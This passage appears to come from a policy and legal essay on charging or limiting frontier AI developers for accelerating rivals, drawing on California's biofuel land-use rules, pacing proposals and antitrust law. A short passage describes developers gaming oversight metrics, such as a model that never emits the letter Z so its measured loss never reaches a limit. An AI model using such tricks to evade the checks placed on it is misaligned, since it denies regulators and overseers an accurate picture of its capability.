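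B might also take more risks because others will pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until B has spent all its own money, so B would have as much to lose as it does now. This is right, but since B would have no more to lose than it does now, any improvement in its conduct has to come from pressure by A and the others. Friedman would consider helping B before it goes bankrupt if its collapse would set back safety research, perhaps with loans that B must repay.

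Some disasters would bankrupt the whole industry. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. After a catastrophe of that size, A could pay no more than everything it owns, however much its release contributed. Shared liability would probably work best for disasters costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which could bankrupt B without bankrupting everyone else.

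### The biofuel precedent

Regulators have already charged companies for what strangers do in response to market changes the companies cause. When fuel makers buy American corn to make ethanol, the price of corn rises, and farmers elsewhere clear forest or grassland to grow more, which releases carbon. Economists call this indirect land-use change. Nobody can trace a given cleared field to a particular ethanol plant.

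California counts these emissions anyway. Under its Low Carbon Fuel Standard, adopted in 2009, a fuel generates credits if its emissions are below the state's target and deficits if they are above it. The California Air Resources Board used a model of world trade to estimate how much extra land farmers would clear for each crop. It spread the resulting emissions over 30 years of fuel production and added the same amount to every unit of fuel made from that crop. An ethanol producer can't avoid the added amount by showing that no farmer cleared land because of its own purchases.

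These are the board's figures, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel:

| Fuel | First figure | 2015 figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn ethanol | 30 | 19.8 | −34% |
| Sugarcane ethanol | 46 | 11.8 | −74% |
| Soybean biodiesel | 62 | 29.1 | −53% |

In 2009, average Midwestern corn ethanol had direct emissions of about 69 grams, compared with gasoline's 96. The extra 30 grams made it slightly worse than gasoline. If credits cost $100 a tonne, 30 grams adds up to about 24 cents per gallon of ethanol, and the 2015 figure to about 16 cents.

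Academic estimates have moved even further, and more than ten years of research didn't settle them. Searchinger and colleagues started much of the debate in *Science* in 2008 with an estimate of 104 grams for corn ethanol. In 2021, Scully and colleagues put it at about 4 grams. A year later, Lark and colleagues concluded that American corn ethanol was probably at least 24 percent worse for the climate than gasoline, largely because of changes in land use.

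Defenders of California's approach reply that leaving out the emissions amounts to estimating them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. That argument is good in the case of biofuels, because using more cropland for fuel nearly always puts some pressure on land elsewhere. It is weaker for AI, because rivals may not speed up at all. In Gan's baseline, a small change in one lab's speed has no first-order effect on the others.

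Under an acceleration charge, a regulator might set a price of $100 million for each point by which a new model beats the best existing score on a capability index. If A's model beats it by three points, A pays $300 million, and B pays nothing if its next model only matches A's. The regulator would have to justify the price once, when it made the rule, instead of proving in each case that A made B hurry.

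This charge would give A a reason to make smaller advances or wait, but it wouldn't make B test its model properly, and B might even save money by rushing out a model that scores just below A's. The regulator would also have much less evidence than California did. Economists have decades of data on crop prices and harvests in many countries, but there are only a few frontier developers. A developer could also reduce its bill by holding down its score on the index used to calculate the charge.

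California's approach also makes more sense for biofuels because the state can't regulate a farmer in Brazil. Charging the fuel producer may be its only way to influence what happens there. If B is in California, the state can require B to run its tests. An acceleration charge would be easier to justify if B were foreign, although slowing A down could then backfire if B kept racing.

The biofuel rules let producers avoid the land-use charge by making fuel from used cooking oil, which is one idea worth copying. An AI regulator could likewise reduce A's bill if A released its model later or to fewer customers. OpenAI's forecasters predicted that a delay would reduce acceleration, but the regulator would need better evidence than that to set the discounts.

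In 2015, the European Union published estimates of 12 grams for cereals, 13 for sugar crops and 55 for oil crops, but only required companies to report them. To reduce the damage, it instead limited fuels from food crops to 7 percent of the energy used in transport. A legislator who doesn't trust any estimate of the acceleration effect could similarly limit speed without charging for it.

### Limits on speed

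The most detailed proposals for a speed limit come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on the rate of progress within democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

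*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the essay, Amodei proposes that the law require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Another principle would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

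The waiting period would apply to both A and B, whatever effect either had on the other. But it restricts only how a company uses its model in research, so A could still sell the model during the wait, and B would feel just as much pressure to launch. The waiting period would do more to limit timeline shortening than corner-cutting. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing would help the hospital patient more. If B needed approval from a government or licensed tester before any release, it couldn't skip the required tests to catch up, though the tests would have to look for dosing errors to protect the patient.

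Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei says is needed. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because human researchers and older models would keep working during each wait. A company that waits alone also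 achieves much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint brought only about a quarter of the benefit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, would limit the models themselves. Davidmanheim quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once pretraining loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a definite safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Several of his colleagues quickly explained that this wasn't yet a specific proposal.

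Such a limit would stop A from pulling far ahead through pretraining, but it would leave A and B free to race in the later stages of training. The limit may also be easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model's measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

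Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit were later relaxed, A and B could both make a sudden jump, and each would have a strong reason to go first. The three still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party decides who has complied, because they think it would provide useful time and companies could improve it later. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for limiting computing power instead.

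The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't limit how fast companies release models, so A could keep every promise in it while releasing models as fast as it liked. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That wouldn't directly slow any developer unless new terms were added.

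The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, published an outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments on the text. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but doesn't say whether it would limit speed. The emergency powers could stop B's model without proof of why B hurried, but only if the danger was serious and immediate, and dosing errors at one hospital might not qualify. The bill would also let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could presumably add a speed limit.

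A legal speed limit, such as a compulsory waiting period, could still help a plaintiff who sues A. In most states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the legislature passed it to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. If A ignored the waiting period, the plaintiff would no longer have to persuade a court that releasing a good model was careless. A hospital patient harmed by a dosing error might still lose, because a limit on self-improving AI is meant to prevent a loss of control.

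*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability, and that responsibility should depend on fault. By that standard, A would owe nothing for B's haste if A's own release was careful and lawful.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law is one reason A and B don't agree to slow down. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to delay better products looks a lot like one. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

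A safety purpose may not be enough to justify the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A and B would be making almost the same argument about AI.

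Friedman thinks genuine agreements on safety practices and outside audits would plausibly be lawful, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Agreements on launch dates or the pace of research are harder to defend, so they need an exemption more. Congress would have to write it narrowly, since executives who meet to discuss when to launch could easily discuss prices too.

A company can avoid the problem by waiting on its own, as Anthropic does, because the ban covers agreements, not independent decisions. Competitors can also lobby together for a speed limit. If Congress sets the pace by statute, A and B only have to obey it and don't need an agreement. That seems like a much better solution, because the companies might not agree even with an exemption. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get every frontier developer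 to accept the same plan.

### What a charge for acceleration might make companies do

A charge for acceleration, whether imposed by a court or a regulator, could make companies more secretive. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he recognised that competitors would benefit, but decided that common safety measures were more urgent. If OpenAI had been charged for helping competitors move faster, its lawyers would probably have told him to keep the figures private.

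Supporters of a charge could reply that it should apply only to commercial releases, and that companies can give sensitive figures to the government in confidence. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research happens without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Such reporting would keep regulators informed, but independent researchers, who have found many of the problems with the companies' own measurements, would still know less.

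A charge on releases alone would also encourage A to keep its best model for itself. A could use the model to speed up its research while its customers got a weaker one and outsiders could not look for the better model's faults. The obvious remedy is to regulate training and internal use as well, as Amodei's framework would by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Supporters of the charge could add that B feels less pressure from a model it has never seen, though B may panic if it suspects that A is hiding something powerful.

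Charging for speed or limiting it could also protect the companies already in front. A newcomer with a much better model would make the leaders hurry, so it could face a large charge just when customers most needed an alternative. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company can benefit from limits on everyone even if its fears about AI are sincere.

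Supporters can point out that a newcomer that only catches up would owe nothing under a charge for advancing the frontier, and that Amodei's framework would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A legislature could also bar competitors from suing over acceleration, so that A couldn't harass a start-up with lawsuits. But a newcomer that overtakes A would still have to pay, and it would probably have less money than A.

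The most serious objection to a charge is that it might stop a careful developer from replacing a careless one. Suppose Firm D's model injures 50 people a year per million users, and A's would injure only 10. If A's release wins 4 million users from D, it prevents 160 injuries a year. Suppose the release also makes B rush out a model that injures 60 people. A's release still prevents 100 injuries overall, but if A must pay for the 60 and gets no credit for the 160, A may decide not to release its model.

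A court can weigh both under negligence law, but a fixed charge per point of capability doesn't reflect both unless the regulator adds a discount for safety. Supporters would rightly insist that A prove the benefit with injury rates or comparable test results, since nearly every developer thinks it is more careful than the others.

Amodei would say that a careful leader wins customers from a careless one and also prompts other companies to copy its safety practices, partly because they want to recruit the same people. He thinks this works best if the careful company is ahead, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can still have some of this influence without leading. Mowshowitz takes up the second concession and argues that Anthropic's strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A charge that makes a careful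 developer wait does less harm than the injury figures suggest if the developer has nearly as much influence from second place, but it could do a great deal of harm if customers would spend those months with D.
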